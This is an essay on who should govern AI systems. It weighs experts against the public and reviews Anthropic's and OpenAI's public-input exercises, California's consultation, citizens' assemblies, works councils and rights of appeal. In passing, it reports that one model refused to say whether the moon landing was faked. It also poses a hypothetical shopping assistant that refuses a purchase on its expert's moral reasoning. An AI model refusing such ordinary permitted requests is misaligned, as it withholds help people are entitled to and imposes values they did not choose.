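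The case for experts is strongest when everybody agrees on what a good result is. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss the philosopher Sune Holm's view that software for deciding which patients to refer to a specialist is legitimate if it is accurate and fair. A patient with a suspicious lump would probably prefer the most accurate software to software that a committee of patients had approved. But Wielinga and Buijsman also describe a study in which people considered an algorithm's decision illegitimate if its grounds were arbitrary or morally wrong, even when the decision went in their favour. They admit that people may object only because they expect bad grounds to lead to bad decisions in the long run.

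Expertise in building AI systems does not entitle companies to decide how those systems are used, just as a government may need engineers to build a dam without letting them decide which valley to flood. Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin, published an essay that describes and rejects the belief that only big technology companies have the knowledge, resources and speed to win an AI race against undemocratic rivals. Even if this belief were true, it would show only that the companies should build the systems.

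### Can the public know better?

One argument against leaving decisions to experts is that democratic decisions would be better. In the simpler of two versions that Steingrüber and Baum consider, people know better than experts what is good for them, or at least would not choose rules that disadvantage themselves. This is plausible for care recipients who know what it is like to wait three hours for help getting out of bed. But people sometimes vote against their own interests, and Steingrüber and Baum ask defenders of democracy to compare real democratic decisions with the best that experts could do.

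The other version uses Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has a probability p of choosing correctly. The probability that the majority is correct is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If p is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as n grows.

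A large group can therefore be very reliable even if each member is only slightly better than a coin toss. A majority of 10,001 voters is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 51% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 49% of the time. If most people share a prejudice, a larger electorate makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The voters' judgments must also be independent. If all 10,001 asked the same AI assistant and voted as it advised, their majority vote would be exactly as reliable as the assistant. Mathematicians have proved versions of the theorem with weaker assumptions, but Steingrüber and Baum say democrats would still have to show that those assumptions hold for the decision at hand.

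The theorem applies to experts as well. If the members of a panel of 101 experts are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is also right about 98% of the time, so we cannot use the theorem to choose between the panel and the public. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. That assumption is awkward because a common reason for wanting democratic decisions is that nobody can be sure what the right moral answer is, or whether there is one.

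### The four claims

Another reply is that rule by experts is wrong even if it leads to good decisions, because the experts would be imposing their values on other people. Steingrüber and Baum interpret this as a worry about coercion. On their account, anyone who uses it to justify a democratic approach has to prove four claims:

1. The rules of an AI system can coerce its users.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
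3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent illegitimate coercion themselves.

The example of the shopping assistant supports the first claim, but only for systems that people cannot easily avoid.

The second claim rests on moral uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum argue that knowing for certain which rules were right would justify imposing them, but we don't know this, so coercion through those rules lacks that justification. This is slightly awkward for democrats, who must be sure that coercion is wrong while being unsure about much else in ethics. Steingrüber and Baum allow that people can be more certain of some moral claims than of others.

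Experts may also have a method for dealing with moral uncertainty. One proposal, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", weights each moral view by how likely it is to be true. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that buying meat is harmless, in which case buying it has a value of 10, and a 30% chance that it is gravely wrong, in which case the value is −50. Refusing to buy it has a value of 0 either way. The expected value of buying is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so the assistant should refuse to buy it.

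This might be a sensible way for the expert to plan dinner, but it is a poor basis for deciding what everybody else may buy, especially as the expert thinks the meat is probably harmless. Shoppers might assign different probabilities, and the method does not determine whose should count.

Steingrüber and Baum raise a bootstrapping problem against the third claim. Any democratic procedure needs rules about who may vote, how to count the votes and what people may say in a debate. Those rules express values such as equality, which some affected people might reasonably reject. A further vote to justify the rules would need rules too. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply might agree on too little to govern an AI system, such as only a ban on helping murderers. Someone would have to add the rest, and could then impose their own values.

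Both problems are real, but neither is unique to democracy. A panel of experts needs rules about who counts as a moral expert, and people disagree about that at least as much as about voting. Democratic procedures at least let people challenge and change the rules, as citizens do when they extend the right to vote. The thin agreement is a problem only if everyone has to agree, which republican theorists do not require. A losing minority can accept a decision as tough luck if its members shared fairly in making it and can challenge it later.

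Against the fourth claim, Steingrüber and Baum argue that experts could prevent coercion by ensuring that people can always choose among several AI systems with different values. This would help the shopper who wants meat but not the benefit claimant, because the benefits office makes the choice. It would also require someone with the power to keep the market open, and if only experts could check that person, everyone else would again depend on the experts' goodwill.

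The republican and relational arguments differ from the argument from coercion mainly in that they do not depend on moral uncertainty. If a panel of experts somehow knew the right rule for every case, Steingrüber and Baum think that this certainty could make its authority legitimate. A republican would still call the panel a master, however kind and wise, as long as nobody outside could check it. Even a reader who accepts the panel's authority would have to explain how the public could recognise such a wise panel, or remove it if its members changed.

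### Combining experts and the public

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and democratic procedures may each be insufficient alone. They suggest that, at least in some fields, the best approach may combine expert judgment with public participation on selected questions and safeguards against monopolies and uniform AI systems. They leave open which questions should go to experts and which to the public.

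Mushkani proposes that residents should have power over an AI system's aims, its limits and the risks they will accept, while experts work out how to meet those terms. For example, care recipients could decide that the software must leave enough time for everyone to get outdoors twice a week, and engineers could then decide how to estimate travel times. The line between these roles is not always clear. A choice between two ways of measuring error may look technical, even though one would lead to more people wrongly losing hours of care and the other to more wasted money.

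Steingrüber and Baum also describe a way to share a single decision. Affected people could list the reasons that matter, and experts could add reasons they had missed or veto some of those listed. Adding reasons seems helpful, since a nurse might know about a risk of pressure sores that few care recipients had considered. The veto is more worrying. If experts could strike out the wish to go outdoors as too expensive, and nobody could overrule them, care recipients would again only be giving advice. Republicans would want the experts to have to argue for the change to people who could refuse it, or at least to hold their veto on terms that care recipients had helped set and could help revoke.

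## What has inviting the public into AI decisions achieved?

Developers and governments have collected many thousands of opinions about AI from the public, and a few of those opinions have changed how a model behaves. In nearly every case, the organisation that asked the questions also decided what to do with the answers. Most of the people consulted were therefore in much the same position as care recipients would be if their experts could strike out their wishes.

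### A public constitution for Claude

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public control of technology, asked 1,002 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. Until then, Anthropic's staff had chosen Claude's principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain how they turned the public's answers into a second set of principles, or constitution, and trained one model on each set.

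A survey company found participants who matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but its data did not let the researchers match them by race. The researchers turned away people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because trials without this filter had produced poor data. The filter makes sense for a survey, but it excludes some people affected by AI, such as a benefit claimant who knows nothing about AI but depends on a score that an AI system produces.

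Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, abuse, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they dropped a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no way to report anything. That reason would be weaker today, now that AI agents can send emails.

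To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one with 95% and 50% agreement would score 0.475. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so both example statements would have been left out, the first only narrowly.

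*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the result as a kind of rule by the majority. Multiplying the shares stops the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one, but it protects only people who vote differently from everyone else on many statements, since the software used those differences to find the groups. Care recipients scattered across both groups would get no protection. A "pass" also lowered a statement's score as much as a "disagree" did, so a proposal that mattered greatly to care recipients could fail because everyone else passed, thinking it didn't concern them. A principle about accessibility for disabled people did get through, but it needed the support of most people who were not disabled.

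Huang and colleagues judged that the two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it was about as good at mathematics and language as the other model, and showed less bias on a standard test in all nine categories tested. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles, and they left the models to resolve conflicts between principles.

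Anthropic never released the public's model as a product, but it did add a principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024. Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the 79-page constitution of January 2026 does not mention the exercise. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its co-authors and thanks outside reviewers.

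Abiri probably goes too far in concluding that Anthropic's researchers showed that democratic input works and that the people who make its products ignored them. The new constitution gives reasons where the old one listed rules, so some of the public's ideas may have survived in another form. But outsiders cannot tell which ones did, and Anthropic did not have to explain to the 1,002 participants why it kept or dropped any of their choices.

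### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting the public's views on how AI should behave. When it published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, it accepted comments from anyone for two weeks (Ramirez-Camara, 2024, *The Model Spec outlines OpenAI's approach to desired model behavior*). It then ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI describes these studies as preparation for much broader public input.

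OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own languages. OpenAI picked requests that people might disagree about, showed participants four possible answers to each, and asked them to rank the answers and explain why. Each person judged five to twenty requests. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec.

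An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and it agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The participants judged only answers, so this figure doesn't measure how many of them approve of the rules. OpenAI also warns that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead of the Model Spec. The participants and the model disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

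OpenAI used both an AI system and a human researcher to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. The researcher worked more slowly but noticed things the AI system missed, such as a conversation in which participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. Nobody asked participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and set the rest aside. The company was less willing to change higher-priority rules, so participants had least influence over the rules that override all the others.

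The staff had some good reasons for caution. Someone ranking four answers to one political question is unlikely to think about a campaign that sends a million tailored messages, a risk OpenAI had to consider. But OpenAI could have described the danger to participants and asked them again. It acknowledges that people judged each case without weighing one principle against another, and that larger changes would need more deliberation.

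### California asks about AI and work

In May 2026, California invited all its residents to give their views on AI and work through an online programme called Engaged California. The state had first tried the programme after the Los Angeles fires, when thousands of people helped to produce 19 recommendations. The questionnaire on AI and work ran from 7 May to 2 July (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). Smaller groups then met online with facilitators to discuss the responses.

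The state would choose members of these groups by lottery from people who had answered the questionnaire and wanted to take part, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. The groups were supposed to reflect the state's workforce (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). A lottery among volunteers can correct some imbalances, but it cannot pick a night-shift cleaner who never heard about the questionnaire. Jeffery Marino, who runs the office in charge, told Government Technology that the quality of the findings depends on how well the state publicises the exercise.

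The state published its report on 13 October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the ideas with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. One participant wanted developers to test models for bias before release. The state promised only that the recommendations would "help guide" its policy.

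Governor Gavin Newsom signed new laws on AI at work about two weeks before the public's report appeared. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the laws limit the use of AI to dismiss, overrule or monitor workers, which gave unions most of what they wanted.

The consultation may have had an effect despite the timing. The California Governor's Office (2026) had said in May that the results would inform all the work under Newsom's order on AI and jobs, and officials may have read the answers as they came in. But people who filled in a questionnaire cannot easily act together, as unions can, to lobby, protest and campaign against politicians who ignore them. Newsom also leaves office in January 2027, and his successor made no promise to be guided by the report.

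### Advice without a right to an answer

The table puts the six questions to each exercise, from the standpoint of affected people.

| Question | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | California, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Published the votes, the method and both constitutions | Published the answers and the method, but participants did not review the rules themselves | Published a report |
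| **Agenda** | Participants proposed principles, which researchers screened | OpenAI chose the requests and the possible answers | The state chose the subject, and participants suggested what it should do |
| **Weight** | Determined an experimental model's principles, and at least one of Claude's | Staff decided which changes to adopt | The report will "help guide" policy |
| **Removal** | None | None | Voters choose the governor and legislators |
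| **Contestation** | None | None | None beyond ordinary politics and the courts |
| **Resources** | Written instructions and answers to common questions | Participants could write in their own languages | Facilitators for the small groups |

All three exercises count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, although the votes in Anthropic's exercise largely settled what one experimental model learned. Both developers asked only about the rules a model should follow, not whether to build more powerful models, what to charge for them, or where to use them on people. Even a constitution written entirely by the public would have left large gaps. Abiri notes that, according to Anthropic, the models it supplies to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution as the Claude available to the public.

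### Feeling heard and having control

A consultation can make people feel fairly treated without giving them any control. Researchers have studied this since the 1970s, mostly in courts and workplaces. Wielinga and Buijsman cite a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, in which students received a target for a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest, but those who spoke when it was too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

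By contrast, Lee and colleagues let groups overrule the algorithm that divided goods among them. Many participants understood an explanation of how the algorithm worked and used it to make sense of the results, but said that this alone did not make them trust the algorithm.

The groups in Lee's experiment had control but mostly did not use it, while the students who spoke too late to change the decision still felt better about the procedure. So we cannot tell whether people had any power from their satisfaction or from the fact that a decision stayed the same. Whether they had power depends on what would have happened if they had wanted something else. A group that disliked the algorithm's division could have replaced it, but a participant who disliked OpenAI's rule on political content could change it only if the company's staff agreed.

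People also care about the reasons for a decision. In the 2022 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, a favourable outcome did not make an algorithm's decision seem legitimate if the grounds were arbitrary or immoral. When the grounds were acceptable, people saw favourable decisions as more legitimate than unfavourable ones. This suggests that a chance to comment may not make up for a bad reason once people know it. An organisation with bad reasons therefore has a motive to withhold them while it invites comments. The study covered only single decisions, so it does not show how people would feel about a company that had consulted them for years.

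More recent work looks at people who influence AI systems, or are affected by them, only indirectly. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed twelve researchers, developers, activists and data workers about their frustrations. They distinguish being informed and giving consent from having agency, which includes being able to shape the result. They note that in some earlier projects, people knew what they were taking part in and had agreed to it, but the researchers tried to "fix" their opinions instead of engaging with them. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this kind of problem is.

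### How agencies turn participation into records

Public agencies may be especially likely to listen without changing anything. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, October 2026) argues that agencies absorb participation by turning it into records. An agency can account only for what it has written down, such as how many meetings it held or how many comments it received on each theme. It usually fixes these categories before anybody speaks. A request to make the software more accurate fits them easily, unlike a demand not to use it at all.

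Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap. They take the idea from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify society to administer it. They argue that the trap does not depend on bad faith, so sincere officials and better-run workshops will not remove it. They examined 22 documents about three American cases, comparing what official documents recorded with what residents and campaigners had said elsewhere.

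The first case is a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in 2016. When somebody calls the county to report that a child may be at risk, the tool scores the family. The county wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" and that it had held six meetings about the project. But it listed mainly outsiders such as service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The county's documents never mention the families as participants. They record a discussion of whether the tool would collect new data, but not the more basic objection that it treats signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child.

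The county's ethical reviewers could not see how anyone could object to using the most accurate tool available. That would convince only people who already accept that the county should be scoring families. A later study found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county followed up a call, and that staff used their own judgement to reduce it to 9%. Staff evidently knew things that the tool did not capture, which is a good reason to consult them but doesn't justify letting them speak for parents, who may fear the staff as much as the tool.

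In Detroit, the public had many chances to object to police facial recognition, but only after the police had bought it. The police signed the contract in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. Residents and civil rights groups then campaigned against it for years. At a hearing in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council voted to extend the contract. One member, James Tate, explained that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool.

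Pandey and Saxena think the council reduced Petty's criticism of how the city treats Black residents to one preference among others, which other preferences could then outweigh. Their complaint is fair if nobody answered her point about race. But residents disagreed with one another, and Tate gave a reason and, as an elected politician, had to face voters. A council can give an argument due weight and still reject it. The original contract was a clearer failure, because nobody outside the police had a chance to stop it.

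The campaign did lead to an ordinance in 2021, which requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. However, it lets the police go ahead without approval in "exigent circumstances", and the police decide what those are. Petty, who by then described herself as "beyond exhausted", expected them to use this exception repeatedly. Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly asking people to testify without answering them is itself harmful, because it wears down their sense that they can act politically. This is plausible, but one campaigner's exhaustion is weak evidence for it, and unsuccessful campaigns of any kind are tiring.

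Oakland came closest to giving residents real control. Since 2016 it has had a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers, which the city set up after residents organised against a surveillance centre at its port. Under a later ordinance, the city cannot acquire surveillance technology until the council has considered the commission's recommendation, decided that the benefits outweigh the costs, and approved the purchase. The police must also report every year on their use of the technology.

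Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's relative success to four conditions: the power to refuse was in the law before consultation started, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to justify each purchase, and the checks continued afterwards. The commission can only advise, so the power to refuse belongs to elected councillors. Oakland therefore gives some support to Himmelreich's view that existing democratic bodies can govern AI, provided the law requires them to decide.

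Judged by the six questions, Oakland does well on weight and contestation but poorly on resources. The commission's right to review every purchase is of limited use if its volunteers cannot find out what the police are doing, and they had no full-time staff to get information out of city departments. In 2021 a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had asked for.

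The lawsuit also shows why records are needed. Without them, nobody could prove that the police had broken the rules. Pandey and Saxena accept this in effect, since they want agencies to publish dissenting testimony and demands not to use a system. The real problem is who chooses the categories and whether an objection recorded in them has to lead to anything. Pandey and Saxena's broader claim, that no amount of careful consultation can escape the trap without outside legal authority, rests on three American cases. They say that one counterexample would refute it, and that they found none in the research they reviewed.

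### The case for modest consultation

Ajmani and colleagues think consultation often does good even without binding power. They write that work with parents, social workers and officials on child welfare algorithms has been "overwhelmingly successful" at improving particular systems for particular groups. One of the studies they cite found that including parents helped designers better understand what might go wrong. But designers can understand a problem without fixing it, and an agency that has already decided to score families may use what it learns to score them more efficiently.

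The developers' exercises provide more direct evidence. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's, and the public's interest in accessibility led to a change in Claude. OpenAI found places where its rules were unclear. The companies would probably have made worse rules if they had asked nobody. Even readers who care only about results should welcome these benefits, which did not require giving participants a veto.

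Consultation can also help people become better able to demand more. Public hearings in Detroit gave campaigners a place to make their case, and the ordinance followed, though it was weak. In Oakland, a local group wrote privacy guidance that the city then included in its official principles. The group warned in the guidance that accountability means more than being "a passive receptacle for feedback". But these groups did most of their organising outside any official process, and an invitation to comment might equally have left them too busy to organise.

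For republicans, a modest consultation is worth having as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for control. A developer that asks tenants what they need this year can choose not to next year.

### What the record leaves open

Organisers have rarely given the public binding power over AI, so it is hard to say what people would do with it. Pandey and Saxena cite a survey of more than 80 papers on participatory AI, in which most projects only consulted people. They also mention a public agency director who said that sharing power "feels a little foreign". We therefore cannot compare similar decisions that people made with and without a final say. Nor do we know whether people would become better informed if their decision counted, or whether companies would try harder to influence them.

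Critics and supporters of public involvement should both be more cautious, because neither can point to a public body that made reckless rules for a major AI model or one that made good rules over several years. Anthropic's experiment shows that a developer can train a model on principles chosen largely by public vote without making it noticeably less capable. But the company had no revenue at stake in that model, and participants never had to decide what to do when two of their principles conflicted.

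Some campaigners want to go much further. The Citizens' Track on AI is trying to bring citizens' assemblies into international negotiations on AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global assembly independent of both governments and AI companies. The exercises so far provide little evidence of how well such an assembly would work, since their participants advised organisations that were free to ignore them.

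## Which institutions could give affected people real control?

Developers can ignore or end a voluntary consultation, so *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) calls for "participation teeth", meaning legal duties that developers cannot waive. The European Union's AI Act is vague on this point. It calls for developers to involve outsiders in managing risks only "when relevant".

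Maas and Moreno Inglés propose that the law require each design process to include an independent person trained in involving the public. This person would advise on whom to include and check how the developers used participants' answers, and participants could contest the result. The law would not list the groups to include, because even two hospitals in one country may diagnose patients differently. Such a rule would make people harder to ignore, but the developer would still decide whether to build the system. Other arrangements would give someone else that decision or the power to block it.

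### Public Constitutional AI

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri 2024) proposes that each country's public help write the principles that developers use to train their models. The government would first teach people about AI and invite proposals from everyone. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives of the main interests would then write a draft, mostly in private so that they could speak frankly and compromise. The public would debate the draft before voters or an elected body ratified it.

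Developers would have to train every model above a certain size or capability on this constitution, and independent auditors could test the results. The state could fine developers who did not comply, or protect compliant developers from some lawsuits. A new AI Court would hear complaints. If it found that a lender's model had refused qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than similar white applicants, the ruling would become part of a public collection of precedents, and developers would train later models on it.

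The ruling might do less for the applicants who brought the case, since Abiri thinks developers cannot constantly retrain models already in use. The court would therefore also need the power to make the lender reconsider their applications.

This design would give people more control over the agenda than the consultations have, because they could propose principles before anybody drafted them. Ratification would give their views weight, and the court would let them contest decisions. But the public could not remove a developer's managers, and poorer groups would still need money to campaign. Like the developers' consultations, the constitution would leave others to set prices and decide where to use a model.

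The hardest problem is that AI companies work across borders. A company might refuse to train a separate model for Denmark, let alone for Malawi, and a small or poor state may not be able to force it to. Abiri acknowledges this problem but does not resolve it. Several countries could write a constitution together, but each public would then have less control over the text. In the United States, a developer could also argue that official principles are compelled speech, like the compulsory flag salute that the Supreme Court struck down in 1943.

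A majority could also write its own views into every model. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), which uses Denmark as its example, proposes marking each provision of the constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A provision would count as contested if a group still disagreed after an informed discussion and the dispute was about values, not facts. The constitution would then print the group's wording beside the majority's. The same body would draft both, so that the losing version was no worse written. Anyone could see if one group kept losing across editions, which would help that group make its case. But the proposal leaves open whether a model would ever act on the losing version.

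### Citizens' assemblies with the power to decide

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and reach a conclusion. Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes making its conclusions legally binding. A national assembly would decide the general purposes for which a country may use AI, and would meet only at intervals to avoid competing with parliament. Separate bodies would set rules for particular fields. One for the care of older people might include older people, carers, care home staff and managers, and perhaps the companies that sell the software.

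In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac proposes that boards of randomly selected citizens govern the algorithms of large online platforms. Aytac prefers them to ordinary regulation because they would restrain the companies without giving governments too much power.

Assemblies on other subjects have rarely had the final say. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member French climate assembly "without filter", but the government later weakened or dropped many of them. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect, because its recommendation led to the 2018 referendum that removed the constitutional ban, but parliament and the voters still made the decision.

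Choosing people by lot can leave out small groups. If 2% of adults depend on a disability benefit, an assembly of 100 would include two of them on average, with a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none. Organisers can reserve places for them, but even ten members could be outvoted every time. For decisions that mainly affect one small group, a specialised body in which that group has many seats or a veto would be better.

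A binding assembly does well on weight, and can also do well on information and resources if its members are paid and can call their own experts. Its control over the agenda depends on who writes the question, because an assembly that can decide only how accurate a fraud model must be cannot reject the model. The public cannot vote out the assembly's members, so people who object to a decision need a court or parliament that can review it.

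Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the hope that assemblies can "scrub power relations from democracy", and to an idealised picture of citizens reasoning coolly about the public interest. This is a strong objection to replacing unions, parties and campaigns with assemblies, because once an assembly has disbanded, its members cannot strike or lobby if a government delays acting. The objection is weaker against letting an assembly settle one limited question while those organisations keep arguing their case outside it.

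### Co-determination at work

Co-determination means an employer must reach agreement with workers' representatives before making certain decisions. In Germany, staff in a workplace with at least five employees can elect a works council. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform. If they cannot agree, a board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been legally entitled to an outside expert at the employer's expense.

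A warehouse operator that wants to use software to time workers' pauses therefore has to bargain with the council. The council could propose software that tracks items instead of people, or that allows more time for each task. Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives both examples, from a discussion of Amazon's warehouses. Few other arrangements give affected people both the power to block a system and the money to understand it.

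This power has limits. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court ruled that a works council could not stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. Most private-sector employees in Germany have no works council. Staff can replace their own representatives but not their managers, except indirectly in companies with more than 2,000 employees, where they elect half of the board that appoints the managers. Even there, the shareholders' side can normally break a tie.

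The EU Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and lets the worker demand written reasons and a review. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them. Couriers gain a strong individual right to contest a suspension, but they have less collective power than a German works council because the platform does not need their agreement.

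Workers can also want things that harm other affected people. The staff of a benefits office might welcome software that halves their workload by rejecting more claims. Co-determination protects the people who work with or under a system, so claimants need their own representatives.

### Public and cooperative ownership

Affected people could become owners themselves instead of checking the existing owners. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that developers have power over other people partly because they own the resources AI depends on, above all computing power. They discuss Trebor Scholz's proposals for online platforms owned by their workers and users, and James Muldoon's plan to hold digital assets in common at the smallest workable level, whether local, regional, national or global.

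The tenants' charity, for example, could form a cooperative with a few hundred advice centres to run a model whose weights a developer had published. Members would elect the board, set its agenda and be able to dismiss it if it ignored them, a power that most other designs leave out. But the cooperative could not afford to train a leading model, so it would still depend on a developer to publish the next one. Tenants who were not members would have no vote, although the model might affect their homes.

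Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that public and cooperative ownership shifts the risk of capture rather than removing it. If a public cooperative owns the computers, whoever writes the rules for sharing them controls who can use them. National AI programmes have a similar problem, because a government may come to depend on one favoured supplier.

Lovén adds that adopting only one of the two reforms can be worse than adopting neither. If developers publish their models but only a few companies own enough chips to run them, those companies stay in control. If the public owns the chips but the models remain closed, people depend on the cooperative that grants access. Licences and rules on access could link the two reforms, for example by reserving public computers for open models. Besides a vote, members of a cooperative would need rights that its board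 cannot take away.

### The right to contest a decision

A claimant who loses her benefits cannot wait for the next assembly or board election. She needs someone who can review her case. According to Abiri, a genuine review requires that people know they can appeal and can do so easily. The reviewer must be impartial and able to see all relevant records, even if a company would rather keep them secret. Deadlines should be short, and silence should not count as a refusal. A successful appeal should correct the decision and, where necessary, the rule behind it.

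European data protection law already gives people some control over automated decisions. If a fully automated decision seriously affects someone, they can usually ask a human to review it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling makes it harder for an organisation to escape the law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

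Courts can also stop a whole system. The Dutch government's SyRI programme combined data from many agencies to pick out people who might be committing benefit fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the government. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside could check how the system assessed risk, and the government had to stop using it.

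Contestation protects individuals and small minorities that would lose a vote, but it leaves the agenda and the choice of managers to others. It also comes late. The worst-affected people may be too ill, frightened or busy to appeal. Free legal help reduces this problem, and so does letting organisations sue on behalf of many people, as they did over SyRI.

### A ledger of what participation changed

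When people help change a rule, the next version of the software may undo the change. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a Participation Ledger, a digital record that links each contribution to the change it led to and to a test that anyone with access can repeat.

Suppose residents notice that a city's design software draws a waterfront without a continuous wheelchair path. The ledger would record their complaint, the terms for the city's use of it, and what they were paid. The developers would alter the software and link the change to a fixed set of test requests that check whether the paths appear. If a later version failed the test, a community representative could issue a "capability voucher" that paused this function until the developers repaired it. The residents could also earn credit, and perhaps payment, each time their test caught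 a problem.

The ledger would improve information and resources, and provide good evidence of whether people's views had changed anything. Mushkani examined documents from four urban AI projects. None fully recorded which contribution had led to which change, and only one clearly stated how it paid people.

But the ledger is "not a legal instrument", and nobody has yet used it to run a public service. A voucher can pause software only if the city has agreed to this in a contract or policy. Developers could leave inconvenient contributions out of the ledger, and a record of who complained could expose people to retaliation. Repeatable tests work better for a request to draw wheelchair paths than for a demand not to use the software at all, so agencies could still fall into the legibility trap that Pandey and Saxena describe.

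### A welfare agency plans to flag fraud

Suppose an agency pays benefits to 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are committing fraud. It wants to buy a model that would flag 90% of the fraudsters and 5% of the honest claimants. The model would flag 900 fraudsters and 4,950 honest people, so about 85% of the people flagged would be innocent. A stricter setting might flag 60% of the fraudsters and 1% of the honest claimants, so the agency would miss 300 more fraudsters but investigate 3,960 fewer honest people.

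The choice between the settings is not purely technical. The table shows what claimants could do at each stage.

| Stage | Consultation | Binding assembly | Right of contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The agency wants to buy the model** | They can object, but the agency can buy it anyway | They can argue for a refusal, which the agency must obey | They can go to court if the plan seems unlawful |
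| **Somebody sets the rules** | They can comment on a draft | They can help choose the setting and the data the model may use | They can ask a court to strike down an unlawful rule |
| **The model flags someone** | They can complain to the agency | They can rely on the assembly's rules, but it does not hear individual cases | They can demand reasons and a hearing before a tribunal |
| **The agency reviews the first year** | They can comment again, if it asks | They can press the assembly to end the programme | They can use a run of successful appeals to attack the rule |

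The agency might stop a cleaner's payments because her hours change every week and the model treats her irregular income as a sign of fraud. If the agency had consulted claimants but given them no further power, she might have warned it about this in advance, and it might have listened. If it had ignored her, she could now only complain to the same office.

In Amsterdam, too, a council that included benefit recipients opposed the city's plan to use a model to pick out suspicious applications. The city tested the model on real applicants in 2023 anyway, and dropped it only after the results showed it was still biased.

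With a binding assembly, the cleaner or someone like her could have helped ban the use of irregular income as evidence, or require that payments continue during an investigation. But the assembly's members might have overlooked cleaners or cared more about catching fraud. If they chose the looser setting after a fair discussion in which claimants had real influence, she could regard the general policy as tough luck, but she would still need a way to show that she had done nothing wrong.

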